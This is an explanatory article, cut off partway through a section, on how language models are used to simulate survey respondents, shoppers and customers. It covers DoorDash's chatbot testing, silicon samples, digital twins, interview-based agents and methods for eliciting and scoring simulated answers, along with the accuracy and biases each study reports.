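# Simulating users with large language models: how it is done, how it is checked and how it misrepresents people

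## What simulated users are and what they are used for

A simulated user, or user simulator, is a language model set up to answer, choose or converse as a person would. Researchers use such models in place of survey respondents and shoppers, and companies use them in place of customers. DoorDash, an American delivery company, used to test each change to its support chatbot by releasing it to a small share of users, often 1%, while staff read the transcripts for problems. Now a language model plays the customer in tests before real customers use the new version.

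Gong and Bamba (2026), in *Inside DoorDash's one-click simulation and evaluation platform for support chatbots*, describe using a language model to turn each past support transcript into a scenario that includes the customer's story, manner and type of problem. One scenario has a "polite, detail-oriented, frustrated" customer whose order was missing three cookies and the pulled pork, and who could not reach the store. The simulator takes that description and chats with the bot, deciding at each turn whether to supply a detail, push back or ask for a human. Order records and refunds come from a mock service, so no real money is paid out. The simulated customer in this scenario asked how long a refund takes and how it differed from credits, then took the $55 refund. Another language model graded the chatbot's side of the chat and failed it for wordiness and for an action outside company policy.

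DoorDash compared simulated conversations with live ones for one feature, questions about order status. In the simulation, 46% of 302 conversations escalated, compared with 44% of 175 live ones. The simulated conversations took five minutes to run, while the live ones took seven hours to collect. The escalation rates are close, but with samples this small the true gap could still be about ten points.

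### What the model does when it plays a person

A language model takes a text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the words "Can you come", after which "home" is likely and "bananas" is not. Replacing "come" with "eat" reverses the odds. The software draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

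To make the model play a person, the experimenter gives it a description of that person before it answers. This persona prompt can range from a few demographic facts to a full interview. Argyle and colleagues used real survey records to write short first-person backstories, with details such as the respondent's race, age, party and church attendance. They then measured the model's probabilities for the two candidates' names after the words "In 2016, I voted for". The model does this without looking anyone up, because the backstory raises the probability of words that tend to follow such a self-description in its training text.

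A model with only this next-token training is a base model. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe it as a mixture of many speakers:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Here u is the next remark, c is the conversation so far, and z is the speaker's hidden state: beliefs, mood, goals. It is as if the model first drew a speaker who could plausibly be in this conversation, and then drew a remark from that speaker. When the context reveals little about the speaker, many different speakers are plausible, and a long life story narrows the range. The formula describes an ideal, which holds to the extent that the training text represents people fairly, and people who write on the internet are not a representative sample of the population.

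Most people have never used a base model, only instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to be helpful assistants, usually by two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the next-token training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers, until the model readily produces similar answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a person, program or second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more probable. Preference optimisation is similar, but uses pairs of outputs in which one is better. Both SFT and reinforcement learning can also train a model to simulate users, if the examples are text that real users wrote or the scores reward outputs that resemble such text.

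Training for helpfulness gives the model a consistent voice. Kang and colleagues argue that this makes the speaker's personality depend less on the conversation, because the speaker is nearly always the assistant. A persona prompt then works as an instruction to the assistant to act a part. Kang's doctoral thesis, *User Simulation via Language Models* (2026), goes further and blames much of the reported failure of simulated users on the use of models trained this way. This claim is disputed, and it comes from a group that builds its methods on base models. Kang and colleagues concede that base models sometimes drift off topic and lose track of what the speaker wanted over a long conversation, and they compared only open models of 24 billion parameters or fewer. Most simulators still run on instruction-tuned models, which are much easier to direct.

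### One person, a group, or a whole conversation

A simulated user can be called accurate if it predicts one person's answer, if it reproduces a group's response distribution (the share of the group that gives each possible answer), or if it behaves as a person would over a whole interaction. Papers and product pages switch between these three meanings.

A simulator's accuracy about individuals can differ greatly from its accuracy about the group. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 customers with missing items each pick one of four remedies. One simulator assigns the four remedies in exactly the right proportions but in random order, without any information about which customer wants which remedy. Another answers "refund" every time.

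| | Refund | Credit | Redelivery | Human agent | Customers predicted correctly | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real customers | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | | |
| Right proportions, random order | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | about 30 | 0 |
| Always "refund" | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0.6 |

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two response distributions, so 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. The random simulator matches the group's distribution exactly but gets about 70 of the 100 people wrong, since the chance of a match is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30. The simulator that always says "refund" does better on individuals but represents the group badly. A good score on one target is therefore no evidence about the other, and optimizing for individual accuracy can make the simulation of the group worse.

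With real data, too, a simulator can come close to a group's average while predicting individuals poorly. For the 2016 US election, the model in Argyle and colleagues' study put the average probability of a Trump vote at 0.432, against 0.477 among the survey's respondents. But for voters who leaned to neither party, its individual predictions were right only 53% to 62% of the time across three elections, when guessing would be right about half the time. Argyle and colleagues say that their method does not imply the model can simulate a specific individual. *Learning to Simulate Individuals from Macro Social Signals* (2026) trains a simulator on aggregate outcomes and tests it on individual behaviour for this reason. DoorDash's 46% and 44% are also group figures, so they would be the same even if the simulator had escalated all the wrong chats.

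A digital twin is a simulator of one particular person, built from that person's data. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) reports that earlier purpose-trained simulators mostly model generic users instead. A short persona prompt cannot produce a twin, because thousands of people fit any short description. Two runs of the prompt "retired nurse, Ohio, votes Democrat" may produce one person who mentions grandchildren and another who mentions never having married. Kang and colleagues point out that the model has sampled two different people who both fit the prompt, which is not an error.

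Simulating a group of users also requires the answers to vary as the group's would. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that an instruction-tuned model can describe a 70/30 split correctly and still give the same answer in 200 separate calls.

A user's behavior over a whole interaction is harder to simulate, because each action changes the situation in which the user picks the next one. A small early error can make the rest of the session unlike anything a real user would do. Balog and Zhai (2025), in *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*, define the goal of user simulation as an agent that can simulate every action a specific user may take when attempting a specific task on a specific system. When the model acts over many steps with memory and goals, this is called agentic user simulation.

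In another of DoorDash's published chats, a simulated customer asked for $18 back on the original payment method. The bot issued credits instead, admitted the mistake and would not reverse it. The simulated customer, whose script called for cooperation, objected once and then asked whether the credits worked on takeaway orders. Each line is something a person might type, but reading the lines one at a time will not show whether real customers give up that easily.

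### Four uses, and why people want them

Social scientists and market researchers use simulated survey answers, most often to test question wordings or find promising hypotheses before paying for a human sample. A silicon sample is a set of simulated respondents used in place of a human sample or alongside one.

Shops and recommendation services simulate browsing, clicking and buying. *SimTrace* (2026), a paper on generating training data for models of web users, describes two earlier systems of this kind. PAARS derives shopper personas from anonymised browsing sessions. SimGym builds buyer profiles for offline A/B tests, which compare two versions of a page without live visitors.

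Testing AI agents with simulated users, as DoorDash does, is now a standard feature of the large cloud platforms. In AWS's *User simulation* tool, the developer writes a profile and a goal, and a model plays that user until it meets the goal or runs out of turns. Google Cloud's *Simulate agent behavior* guide describes how a model can generate test cases from the agent's own instructions and tool definitions, without customer data. This is convenient for a new product, but the test cases then cover customer needs the developer already thought of, whereas DoorDash's scenarios start from real people's complaints.

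The fourth use is training AI assistants. During reinforcement learning, the simulated user talks to the assistant thousands of times and supplies the feedback the assistant learns from. A bad simulator does more damage here than in a test, because the assistant adapts to the simulator's quirks.

The most obvious attraction of simulated users is their low cost. Kang's thesis puts the usual price of an hour of a human participant's time at $18 to $61, and an hour of a simulated participant's at about $0.02. It reports a saving of 90 to 300 times, but those prices imply 900 to 3,000 times. Neither figure includes the cost of the human data needed to check whether the simulation is any good.

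Speed matters most to people who change their systems daily. *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale* (Warne, Gong and colleagues, 2026) explains that DoorDash's older support system was a hand-built decision tree, so an engineer who changed one branch could trace the effect. Engineers can't trace changes to a language model's prompt this way. A new line may help one kind of customer and hurt another, and they can only find out by running conversations. Running them on live traffic exposes real customers to any faults.

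Simulated users also allow some comparisons that are not possible with real ones. Balog and Zhai note that logs record only how people behaved with the version of a system that existed at the time, and that people in repeated studies tire and learn. A simulated user can try each of two versions of a product without having seen the other, even if one is unreleased. Balog and Zhai add that a simulator need not be perfect to be useful, since in tests of search engines, incomplete data seldom changes which of two systems scores higher. The comparison is fair as long as the simulator errs about equally for both versions, but a simulated customer with too much patience will favour the more long-winded of two chatbots.

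### From hand-written agendas to generative agents

Simulated users predate large language models. In the 2000s, engineers wanted spoken dialogue systems to learn by trial and error what to say next. In principle, a system could learn from human callers or recorded calls. But Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues explained in *A survey of statistical user simulation techniques* (2006) that there were too many possible dialogues to explore that way. Researchers therefore built simulated users.

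Dialogue researchers had doubts about simulated users from early on. In 2005, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues observed in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* that researchers rarely tested strategies trained on simulated users with real people. Two years later, the same Cambridge laboratory ran such a test. In *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues trained a dialogue system against a simulator and found it highly competitive in an extensive study with human subjects. The simulator had an explicit goal, such as finding a cheap restaurant in the centre and its phone number, and an agenda, which was a stack of things still to tell or ask the system. *Statistical User Simulation with a Hidden Agenda* describes the goal and agenda together as a compact model of the user's "state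 of mind", which the simulator updated as the dialogue went on. Writing the simulator's rules by hand took a lot of work, and such rules are hard to carry over to new subjects, as *MUSE* (2026) notes in its short history of the field.

In 2019, Google researchers released RecSim, a configurable simulator that let developers define artificial users and test a recommendation policy on them over many steps. Balog and Zhai class most simulators built before language models as predictive, meaning that they chose from a short list of actions, such as click or no click. A language model can instead write the text a user might produce, such as a search query or a complaint.

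Argyle and colleagues brought the idea to surveys with GPT-3, a model that OpenAI had released in 2020. For each respondent in three waves of the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters, they created one simulated subject with the same background. The reasoning behind a silicon sample fits in one line. If V is the vote and B the background, then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) P(B), summed over all backgrounds B.

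Without survey data, GPT-3 supplies both P(B), the distribution of people's backgrounds, and P(V | B), the distribution of votes given a background. Its P(B) reflects who writes on the internet. Argyle and colleagues took P(B) from the survey and only P(V | B) from the model. This corrects the mix of people in the sample but not any errors the model makes about how people of a given background vote, so they compared its answers with those of the human respondents, group by group. The vote predictions took 15,626 queries and cost $75.

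*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) simulated the behaviour of 25 characters in a small virtual town, each starting with a one-paragraph description. A language model produced their behaviour, and the surrounding software kept a written record of everything that happened to each character. Before each action, the software retrieved the memories that scored highest for relevance, recency and importance. It also periodically condensed memories into broader conclusions ("reflection") and drew up daily plans. The researchers specified only that one character wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party. Over two days of game time, characters passed on invitations, asked each other out and arrived at the right time.

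Park and colleagues set out to make the characters believable, and tested this by interviewing them. This did not require a comparison with real residents, and none existed. One of the most common faults was stiff, over-formal speech, which came from ChatGPT, the instruction-tuned model the characters ran on.

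## Describing the person the model should imitate

A detailed persona prompt takes more work to prepare and more computation to run than a short one. Researchers hope the detail will make the model answer like one particular person instead of like people in general.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tested five kinds of description on the same people. Park also led the virtual-town study, but this time the subjects were real: 1,052 US adults who gave a two-hour interview, filled in questionnaires, and answered the questionnaires again two weeks later. A model then answered 150 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes, in each person's place. It never saw that person's own answer to the question at hand. The first version of the study used GPT-4o. In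 late 2026 the team reran it with Claude Opus 5.5, which produced these results:

| Description in the prompt | Prompt length (tokens) | Model cost per person | Answers matching the person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic list | 686 | $0.32 | 60.4% |
| Paragraph the person wrote | 679 | $0.32 | 59.7% |
| Survey answers | 10,606 | $3.04 | 69.3% |
| Interview transcript | 21,216 | $0.72 | 69.4% |
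| Survey answers and interview | 31,230 | $1.91 | 72.8% |

The costs are list prices for about 244 answers per person. Prompting with survey answers costs more than prompting with the longer transcript because the software has to remove the question it is predicting from each prompt, whereas the provider can process a fixed transcript once and reuse it. Both costs are small compared with the $60 each participant received for the interview and the first round of questionnaires and experiments.

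For comparison with the last column, predicting the sample's most common answer for everyone scores 59.3%. The participants themselves repeated 79.5% of their answers two weeks later.

### Labels, lists and invented biographies

A country or group label takes no effort to collect, but it doesn't distinguish between members of the group, so it suits only questions about groups. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a simulator built without interviews or individual records. Its answers to opinion surveys had a total variation distance of 0.061 from the real ones, the same as Claude Opus 5.5 achieved from a prompt with a few worked examples. On held-out questions from survey families it had trained on, the simulator's distance was 0.045, against 0.056 when the national figure was used instead, so the group label reduced the error by about a fifth. On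 entirely new questions, Opus 5.5 did better, with a distance of 0.033 against the simulator's 0.047.

If a public survey has already asked the question, even rich descriptions of people may add nothing to a prediction of how a group will answer. Park and colleagues compared their participants' answers with the public 2022 GSS on 132 shared questions. The GSS response distributions were closer to the participants' (a distance of 0.071) than those of simulations built from each participant's own survey answers and interview (0.106). The extra data did help predict each participant's answers.

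A demographic list is the next step up, and most silicon samples use one. Recruitment panels usually supply this information along with the respondent. The list should help the model reproduce differences between groups, but in the table, using it beats always guessing the most common answer by only about one point. When asked how happy they were, all 1,052 simulated people gave the same answer.

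A researcher who has only such a list of demographics can ask a model to expand it into a biography with a job, hobbies and worries. This is almost free, and the result reads like a description of a real person. But the model generates the added details from the demographics, so they contain no information about anyone real, and any bias in how the model portrays such people enters the prompt as fact. DAPLab, a Columbia University research group, reports that richer persona descriptions led to more progressive results in its simulations of people, an effect it calls a "blue-shift". The finding covers richer descriptions in general, so invented details are only one possible cause.

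Judging by the results of Park and colleagues, detail itself is probably not the cause. On questions related to ideology, simulations built from a paragraph people wrote about themselves leaned 0.12 standard deviations towards liberal answers. The lean was 0.03 with a demographic list and practically zero with survey answers and an interview. A short self-description may leave out the person's politics, which the model then has to guess. Letting a model condense real information did little harm. When GPT-4o reduced the interviews to bullet points, the match fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%.

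### A description learned from one conversation

Companies often already hold records of what a person has done, such as purchases, clicks and support chats, though the person may never have agreed to their use in a simulation. These records should add details that people leave out when they describe themselves, for instance that a customer writes in fragments and gives the order number only when asked.

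Someone still has to turn the record into a prompt, usually by asking a general-purpose model to summarise it. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, trained a small model, UserRepGen-4B, to do this. It reads one conversation between a user and an AI assistant and writes separate descriptions of the task the user wanted done and how the user behaves, so the description of behaviour can be reused with a different task.

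The training is based on the idea that a description's faults appear only when a simulator uses it. One model writes a description of the user, and a simulator uses it to play that user in a new conversation with an assistant. A third model compares the new conversation with the real one and notes what the description missed. The first model then revises the description. When Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, wrote the descriptions, one round of feedback raised the average fidelity score from 3.41 to 4.93 on a scale of 1 to 10, and ten rounds raised it to 6.10.

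Simulating whole conversations for every new user is slow, so Mehri and colleagues trained UserRepGen-4B on 3,200 conversations to write the improved description at the first attempt. Training lowers −log G(r* | C), where G(r* | C) is the probability that the model assigns to the improved description r* given only the conversation C.

On 700 test conversations, its descriptions led to more faithful simulations than those of GPT-5.5, a far larger model. In that test, the simulator had to rebuild the conversation the description came from, so a description could score well by recording what happened. More usefully, the descriptions also improved simulations on tasks the user had not attempted in that conversation, and made simulated users less alike. The same model, GPT-5.4 mini, served as the user, the assistant and the judge in the main test, although the team checked the judge against human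 preferences.

### The Columbia digital twins

A long questionnaire takes much more of a person's time. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues published data on over 2,000 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions, taking about 145 minutes across four sessions. More than half of the questions came from personality tests. Others covered reasoning ability, attitudes to money and risk, classic experiments on biased thinking, and what the person would pay for various products. Each person's complete record is about 128,000 characters long, and pasting it into a prompt makes a digital twin of that person.

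Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then gave these twins their hardest test so far. They invited the same people back for 19 new preregistered studies on subjects from luxury goods to hiring algorithms and misinformation. The studies had 1,784 participants and measured 164 outcomes. Playing each person's twin, GPT-4.1 answered the same questions. For comparison, it also answered them with only 14 demographic facts about the person, and with no personal information.

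| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here is one minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, measured as a fraction of the scale's width. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Even random answers score fairly high on this measure, so 0.748 is less impressive than it sounds. The model's accuracy is 32% of the way from random to perfect with the full record, and 28% of the way with no personal information. The difference in accuracy between the full record and demographics alone is not statistically significant (p = 0.37).

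Correlation measures whether people who score higher than others have twins who also score higher. Peng and colleagues illustrate how this differs from accuracy with two people of similar background who rate their sense of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might answer 3 and 3, and full twins 3 and 5. Every twin is off by one point, so the two pairs are equally accurate, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order. In the real data for that question, using the full record of 500 questions raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. The full record is therefore more useful to a marketer choosing whom to contact first than to someone predicting what a given customer will answer.

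Even on ordering, an average correlation of 0.197 is weak. To find out whether the model was failing to use the record or the record contained too little, the team trained a conventional prediction program, XGBoost, on the same records plus up to 650 people's real answers to each new question. Its correlation stayed below 0.29, so much of the weakness lies in the record, which contains little information about how someone will react to an unfamiliar article or job advert. The twins, which had seen no answers to the new questions, did as well on ordering as XGBoost trained on about 180 people, but on closeness they did only as well as XGBoost trained on about 75.

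The team also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, several Gemini models up to Gemini 3 Pro, and a GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the data set, but none of them improved the results. The original GPT-4.1 with random sampling turned off had the best correlation, 0.232.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues sort the twins' errors into five kinds. The first, which they call insufficient individuation, is that the twins were too much alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the model's answers with no personal information (an average gap of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to the real person's (0.252). Even a good predictor's answers normally vary less than people's, because a best guess leaves out individual differences that can't be predicted. But in the GSS data of Park and colleagues, a conventional classifier's predictions had 0.85 of the real spread,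 while demographic simulations had only 0.70, well below what this effect alone would explain.

The second is stereotyping. The gap between full twins and demographic twins was only 0.132, which Peng and colleagues took to mean that the full twins relied heavily on demographics despite having 500 other answers. That comparison is a little unfair, since two outputs of one model will usually resemble each other more than either resembles a human. The two kinds of twin were also almost equally accurate, which is better evidence of this reliance.

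The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, which the paper calls representation bias.

The fourth distortion is ideological, though it doesn't fit a left–right scale. Compared with their human counterparts, the twins expressed more trust in other people and more willingness to pay taxes for universal healthcare. They were also more accepting of hiring by algorithm and found targeted advertising less intrusive. Yet they rated ideas as less creative for coming from humans.

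Finally, the twins were too rational and too well informed. On questions with correct answers, they tended to get everything right. Adding a third, inferior product often shifts people's choice between two others, but the twins did not show this effect. In a newly designed study, they also did not show people's tendency to stick with a preselected option. They showed it strongly in a famous older study, probably because the model's training text describes that study and its result. A twin that reproduces a well-known result may therefore be repeating published findings.

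### What the 85% figure means

The interview agents have a much better reputation than the twins, mostly because of one number. In their first version, Park and colleagues reported that agents built from interviews were 85% accurate on the GSS. This is a ratio:

relative accuracy = (agent's agreement with the person) ÷ (person's agreement with themselves two weeks later)

People change some of their answers within two weeks, so dividing the agent's match rate by people's own consistency is fairer than expecting 100% agreement. The agent matched about two thirds of the answers, which is 85% on this relative scale. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) puts agents given only demographics at about 70% on the same scale.

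The ratio makes weak predictors look better than they are. Dividing the Opus 5.5 averages in the same way gives 87% for interviews and 76% for demographics, but predicting the most common answer for everyone scores 75%. The ratio can also exceed 100%, since a consistent guess may match an inconsistent person's answers more often than those answers match each other. This happened with GPT-4o on the question of whether the respondent's mother worked while they were growing up. The revised paper leads with raw accuracy instead. It also drops 27 questions that the interview had nearly duplicated and corrects several errors, one of which had inflated the GPT-4o interview agents' correlation on the GSS from 0.61 to 0.74.

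The interview followed a script that other researchers had written for the American Voices Project, a study of American life, so its topics were not chosen to suit the test. An AI interviewer asked each person the scripted questions and about 80 follow-ups of its own. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average. Removing a random 80% of each transcript lowered the match only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so someone planning to build such agents could probably manage with a much shorter interview.

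Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of people, and a fourth holds equity in it. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company, but made the revisions afterwards. The transcripts remain private, so outsiders cannot use them to rebuild the interview agents.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The Columbia twins look just as good as the interview agents on the scale that made those agents famous. In their first test, on held-out questions from the original questionnaire, the twins had a raw accuracy of 72% and a relative accuracy of 88%. But in the 19 new studies, the same twins reached a correlation of only about 0.2.

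Part of the gap comes from how each team computes correlations. Park and colleagues mostly correlate across questions for one person, while Peng and colleagues correlate across people for one question. The first kind can be high without any knowledge of the individual, because nearly everyone gives high answers to some questions and low answers to others. For example, participants in the interview study played five economic games, such as deciding how much money to share with a stranger. For GPT-4o interview agents, the correlation across the five games for each person was 0.42 in a subset of 100 people. The correlation across people within each game averaged 0.09 in the full sample.

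The scoring does not fully explain the gap, because Opus 5.5 with interviews and surveys reached an estimated correlation across people of 0.64 on GSS questions with ordered answers. The bigger difference is in the questions. The GSS covers religion, family, work and politics, which people also talk about when asked for their life story. The transcripts contain the answers to about one in ten scored questions and enough evidence to infer the answers to about another four in ten. For instance, a participant who mentions studying full time probably has no boss. The twins had to predict reactions to new material that their questionnaire hardly covered.

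The interview agents did no better on tasks equally far from the transcript. In the economic games, the average error was 0.29 with surveys and interviews, 0.27 with demographics and 0.28 when predicting the sample's average. Both studies therefore suggest that a rich description helps with questions close to what it covers. Park and colleagues give the example of an interview about fashion, which would waste money if the task concerned exercise.

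They also looked for the five distortions in their own data. With demographics alone, the simulated answers matched those of a generic simulation 75% of the time and the real person's 61% of the time, much as the Columbia team had found. With surveys and interviews, they matched the generic simulation 64% of the time and the real person 73%. Stereotyping also reversed, by a smaller margin, and the accuracy gap between education groups shrank from 6.9 points to 2.7. Excess rationality did not change; in a game where players pay into a shared pot, participants contributed 74% of their money on average, and their simulated versions 56%. The test used different people, different questions and a newer model, so it does not overturn the Columbia results, but it suggests that several of the distortions depend on what goes into the prompt.

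Newer models also help modestly. Given the same prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol matched 50 participants' GSS answers five percentage points more often than GPT-4o did.

### Adding memory and action

Agentic simulators, which have to act over many steps, add software around the model. A typical design has a profile module that holds the persona prompt, a memory module like the one Park and colleagues built for their virtual town, and an action module that turns the model's output into a permitted step, such as clicking, searching or leaving the site.

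In *COGENT*, Chi, Davies and colleagues (2026) take this much further for people using a desktop computer. They argue that telling a model to "act frustrated" produces text about frustration that nothing connects to behaviour. The same objection applies to DoorDash's "frustrated" customer, because the word may change the tone of the messages without making the customer give up any sooner.

COGENT divides each step among five modules. The first captures the screen. The second works out which parts of it the user notices, what they recall and how they understand the situation. The third updates states such as frustration and decides whether to continue, rest, ask for help or give up. The fourth picks an action from remembered procedures, visible buttons and exploratory guesses, and the fifth carries it out. The modules share a memory, a running account of the situation, and a list of traits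 and states. After the first module, only the fifth receives the original screenshot, and it uses the image only to locate the target already selected, so the simulated user can't click a button it hasn't noticed.

Researchers can then change one thing about the user and trace the effect. When its memory was empty, the simulated user clicked through several unfamiliar icons and needed six inputs to open the file manager. It needed only one click when its memory included knowledge of the icons. When a report failed to load, the user retried if its initial frustration was low but asked for help after one attempt if it was high. Chi and colleagues recorded one run for each condition, which demonstrates that the controls work but not whether real frustrated people ask for help at that point.

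Across 1,208 recorded human actions, COGENT running on GPT-5.4 predicted exactly what the person did next 59.8% of the time, compared with 53.7% for the same model simply instructed to imitate a user. On 43 Windows tasks, COGENT's sequences of actions were also closer to those of human users. Its internal states were less convincing when compared with 42 people's reports of effort, sleepiness, frustration and similar states. COGENT largely reproduced which states rise and fall together, but it misjudged how strongly they do so and how they affect behaviour.

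## Turning model output into predicted answers and scoring them

After giving a model a persona prompt and a survey question, the experimenter has to turn its output into a distribution of answers. Four methods are common: reading the probabilities the model gives to the answer letters, asking it to state percentages, collecting answers from many simulated respondents, and letting it answer in its own words and mapping the text onto a scale.

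The choice of answer format can matter more than the choice of model. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 the same questions about US social attitudes in two formats. When the model gave one answer per simulated person, its distribution of answers diverged from the real one about eight times as much as when it stated percentages (0.090 against 0.011 on the Jensen–Shannon measure, where 0 means identical). Its accuracy in predicting individuals' answers was nearly the same in both formats, at 58.7% and 58.3%. A lookup table of the usual answers for each demographic group scored 58.9%.

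### Reading the answer letters

Suppose the question is "How much do you trust vaccines?" and the options run from A (a lot) to D (not at all). If the prompt ends where the answer letter belongs, the model gives each letter a probability of coming next. The experimenter rescales these four probabilities to sum to one, which gives a distribution over the options. If A has a probability of 0.60 and all four letters together have 0.90, A's share becomes 0.67. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) describes this procedure, which needs only one run of the model and has no sampling error.

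Treating the probabilities of the answer letters as the predicted distribution of answers works reasonably well for base models. In instruction-tuned models, most of the probability falls on one or two letters. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) measured this with entropy, on a scale where 0 means that everyone gives the same answer and 1 means an even split. People's answers to the World Values Survey averaged 0.77. The letter probabilities of three open instruction-tuned models, each told to answer as a typical member of a national group, averaged between 0.17 and 0.51.

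Using token probabilities also has practical problems. The order of the options shifts the probabilities, many providers reveal probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, and a single letter can't represent an answer to a "check all that apply" question. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) compares eight methods on ten open models and advises against using token probabilities. It suggests first trying methods that restrict the model's written output to the permitted answers.

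### Asking for percentages

The simplest way to predict a group's answers with an instruction-tuned model is to ask the model for them. A typical prompt describes the group, gives the question and tells the model to "estimate what percentage of your group would choose each option". The model then forecasts the group's answers without having to role-play any of its members.

A model can also state percentages for a very long list of options in one call. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) considers a choice among 300 airports. Reading token probabilities would take 300 to 900 runs of the model for each distribution, and sampling single choices would take thousands of calls to estimate how often rare destinations are chosen. One call asking for percentages returned 34 or 35 different destinations.

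However, the percentages a model states may not match its own behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that the answer with the highest stated percentage differed from the answer letter the model was most likely to produce on 37% of World Values Survey questions. Neither method was clearly better at predicting people's most common answer. The stated percentages came closer to the spread of people's answers, but they erred slightly in the opposite direction from the letter probabilities, with an entropy of 0.83 to 0.87.

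A prediction that gives every answer a similar percentage scores well when a population's answers are evenly split, even if the model knows nothing about that population. Mongolians' answers, for example, were spread almost evenly. Of 66 countries and regions, Mongolia's answers were the second closest to the percentages stated by OLMo-3.1-32B, although the model's training data contained almost no Mongolian text.

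The difference between a model's stated percentages and its answers when asked to pick a letter matters little for forecasting a poll. It matters more when the same model will be run as a simulated user, because the model may never act out the population that its percentages describe. Liu and colleagues suggest taking a weighted average of the stated percentages and the distribution of the model's letter choices. Over six models, this raised agreement with the model's own top answer from 71.6% to 95.6% of questions, but it also raised the total variation distance from people's answers from 0.288 to 0.338.

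### Sampling many simulated respondents

Researchers need to simulate people individually if they want to see how answers to two questions are related, or to ask a respondent to explain an answer, because percentages for a whole group don't include individual responses. They usually send each persona to the model separately and count the answers.

The number of draws limits the precision of the predicted shares. With 100 independent draws, the standard error on an option that 10% of people choose is three percentage points. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) included a version with five draws, so every predicted share was a multiple of 20%. Drawing more helps only if the model's answers vary, and instruction-tuned models often give the same answer repeatedly.

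When a question allows several answers, simulated panels can completely miss answers that many real people give, as Doudkin (2026) found in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*. Doudkin, who works for the company Minds AI Labs, built panels of up to 500 simulated respondents, each described by four demographic facts. The main comparison had 128 cases, counting each answer option once per model, and in 66 of them no simulated respondent chose the option. With two of five models, no simulated American had visited an emergency room, though 22.1% of real respondents had. With two of three models, no simulated German named immigration as an important issue, compared with 23% of real ones. The 500 respondents shared only 57 to 120 distinct prompts, so the panels were less varied than their size suggests, but that can't explain a gap of 23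 points.

Doudkin then asked the same models for the national percentages directly, without personas. The average error fell from 12.39 percentage points to 6.27, and the direct question was more accurate in all nine comparisons. Asking each persona how likely it was to choose each option did about as well, with an average error of 5.34. A panel can therefore come close to a published poll without simulating anyone, so such a match alone is very weak evidence that a seller's simulated panel works. For three narrow demographic groups whose results had never been published, neither the panel nor the direct question was more accurate than using the national figures.

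Base models are much better suited to sampling. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 59 economic questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. For the sampled answers, each model spoke as an interviewee without seeing the options, and another model sorted the replies into categories. These are the average total variation distances from people's answers, over the general public and six groups:

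| Model | Stated percentages | Sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.236 | 0.263 |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | 0.213 | 0.458 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.278 | 0.248 |
| Olmo 3 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.285 | 0.372 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.223 | 0.274 |
| Olmo 3 32B, instruction-tuned | 0.185 | 0.427 |
| Even guess | 0.271 | 0.271 |

When sampled, the tuned models did far worse than an even guess, although the team had raised their temperature, the setting that makes less likely words more frequent, to 1.5. The base models' sampled answers only roughly matched an even guess by this measure, on average. But two of the three tuned models did better than their base versions at stating percentages. This difference between the two methods probably explains some of the conflict in the literature, since some studies sampled answers and others asked for forecasts.

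### From free text to a scale

Models asked for a number on a rating scale tend to pick the middle one. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) let the model answer in words instead. The team, from the consumer-goods company Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs, had 57 surveys with 9,300 responses, in which Americans rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy a proposed personal care product.

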